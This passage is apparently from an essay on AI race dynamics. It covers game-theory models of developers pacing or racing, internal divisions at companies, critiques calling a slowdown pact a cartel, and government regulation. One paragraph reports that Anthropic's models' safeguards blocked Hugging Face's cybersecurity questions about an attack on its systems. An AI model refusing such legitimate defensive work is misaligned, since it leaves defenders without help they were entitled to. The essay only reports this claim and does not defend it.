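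In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, players could build up leads over several rounds. Safe development moved a player forward one step and unsafe development one and a half, and whoever had gone further by the end won a prize. Players took more risks when they fell behind, so a single unsafe round could start a sequence in which each player cut corners to catch up with the other.

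Rapid progress can also make an agreement impossible if developers wait too long for assurance, even if the companies and their preferences stay the same. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, dangerous systems remain dangerous during a pause until safety research catches up. Two equally matched firms stop and wait if they are only slightly ahead of safety research. If they are far enough ahead, they would lose too much by waiting and would still be exposed to disaster for most of the pause, so they race, even though they would have paced development if they had started earlier.

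Experiments with many low-stakes rounds probably make learning look more useful than it would be in an AI race, where a failure could be catastrophic. The fixed pairs in van Huyck and colleagues' experiment learned to cooperate because failure cost them only a few cents, and some took as many as seven rounds. If each failed round had carried a 20% chance of ending the game for good, a pair that failed seven times would have had only a 21% chance of surviving to use what it had learned.

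The finality of a disaster can also encourage restraint, since each firm can count on the other wanting to avoid one. Fudenberg and Koh's two firms can sustain pacing another way, by threatening to race forever if either abandons it. If the risk is low enough for that threat to be believable, it works whenever both firms prefer permanent pacing to permanent racing. Both must be patient, though, and understand the danger correctly before anything has gone wrong.

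### Companies are not single players

Even when a company's best choice is clear, its executives, directors and investors may disagree about joining a delay. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in their model of countries. An American government plays a second game against the other party, with an election every four years, and may put winning elections ahead of the country's long-term interest.

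Karpf believes that Amodei's concern about AI is real but comes second to his commercial ambitions, since Anthropic is going ahead with its stock market flotation. The flotation doesn't prove that Amodei is insincere, because the company needs money to stay near the frontier, and Amodei thinks its influence depends on being there. But new shareholders will have their own views about delays, so a rival has to judge whether Anthropic will still keep a promise it made before the flotation.

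Suppose a company keeps its promise only if its executives, board and investors all continue to support it, and each group independently has a 90% chance of doing so. The company then has a 73% chance of keeping its promise. A developer in version (a) that depends on three such companies has a 39% chance that all three will, which still exceeds the 25% it needs. If each group's support is only 80% likely, that chance falls to 13%, which is below the 25% threshold. A chief executive's sincerity gives rivals much less assurance in the second case.

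Internal divisions can also make companies more cautious. Employees who think their company is breaking a promise can object, resign or tell the public, so racing in secret is harder for a company than for the single calculating player in the model. Alberto credits Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic with helping to bring safety concerns into the mainstream. A company that wanted rivals to trust its promises could protect employees who report violations, and it would give up little by doing so if it intended to comply.

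### Would success be a cartel?

Critics of pacing reject the assumption, made so far, that the public should want the companies to succeed in coordinating. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that leading AI companies lose money because each has to spend heavily to keep up with the others, and that an agreement to slow down would let them cut spending without being overtaken. New safety rules would be easier for them to afford than for small competitors. On this view, a waiver from antitrust law would legalise the kind of arrangement the law exists to prevent.

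The article also raises a historical objection to transparency. American railway companies lobbied for published rates to keep prices high, because published rates exposed any cartel member that secretly offered its customers a discount. Evaluators who check that every AI company is keeping to an agreed pace would similarly expose any company that exceeded it. The comparison is accurate about how monitoring works, since anything that assures a developer that its rivals are holding back will do so whether they are holding back for safety or for profit.

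Slowing down could also remove useful products. According to the article, Hugging Face couldn't use Anthropic's models to analyse the July attack on its systems because the models' safeguards blocked cybersecurity questions, so it used GLM, a Chinese open-weight model. Rules that held back open models could leave defenders more dependent on a few companies. Delays would also harm patients if Amodei is right that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years.

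Alberto replies to the more cynical critics that a commercial interest doesn't cancel a sincere one, and that Amodei was calling for safety regulation long before he had the power to impose it. Asking only who benefits is also inadequate. An assurance game exists only if the companies gain from joint restraint, so both sides would expect them to gain, and the source of the gain matters more than its existence.

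Fudenberg and Koh's example helps separate the two possibilities. Their two firms earn about 16% more by pacing when racing is dangerous, but would earn 25% more by racing if the danger disappeared, so they slow down only to avoid a disaster. However, the model assumes that development costs nothing and therefore leaves out the savings that The American Conservative suspects the companies want. A real company can gain both by avoiding a disaster and by spending less on development, and it may not know how much each matters.

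Some designs would make a safety agreement harder to use as cover for a profitable cartel. The companies could commit to spending what they save on safety research, or accept a delay that ends automatically unless an outside body finds it still necessary. They could also leave prices and existing products alone and exempt developers well behind the frontier. With that exemption, however, the lag of about three months would limit how long a delay could be useful. Exempting small and open competitors will usually weaken an agreement's protection against a catastrophe, but including them will make it look more like a cartel.

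Karpf proposes that governments set the pace and hold companies liable for the harm they cause, instead of trusting an industry to design its own rules. Amodei has moved some way towards this. His November essay proposes legislation covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on self-improving AI, and pacing. A public law can be challenged in ways a private agreement can't, and it would bind companies that never volunteered. But the economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit, and Anthropic will have much more influence over such a law than a start-up or a member of the public.
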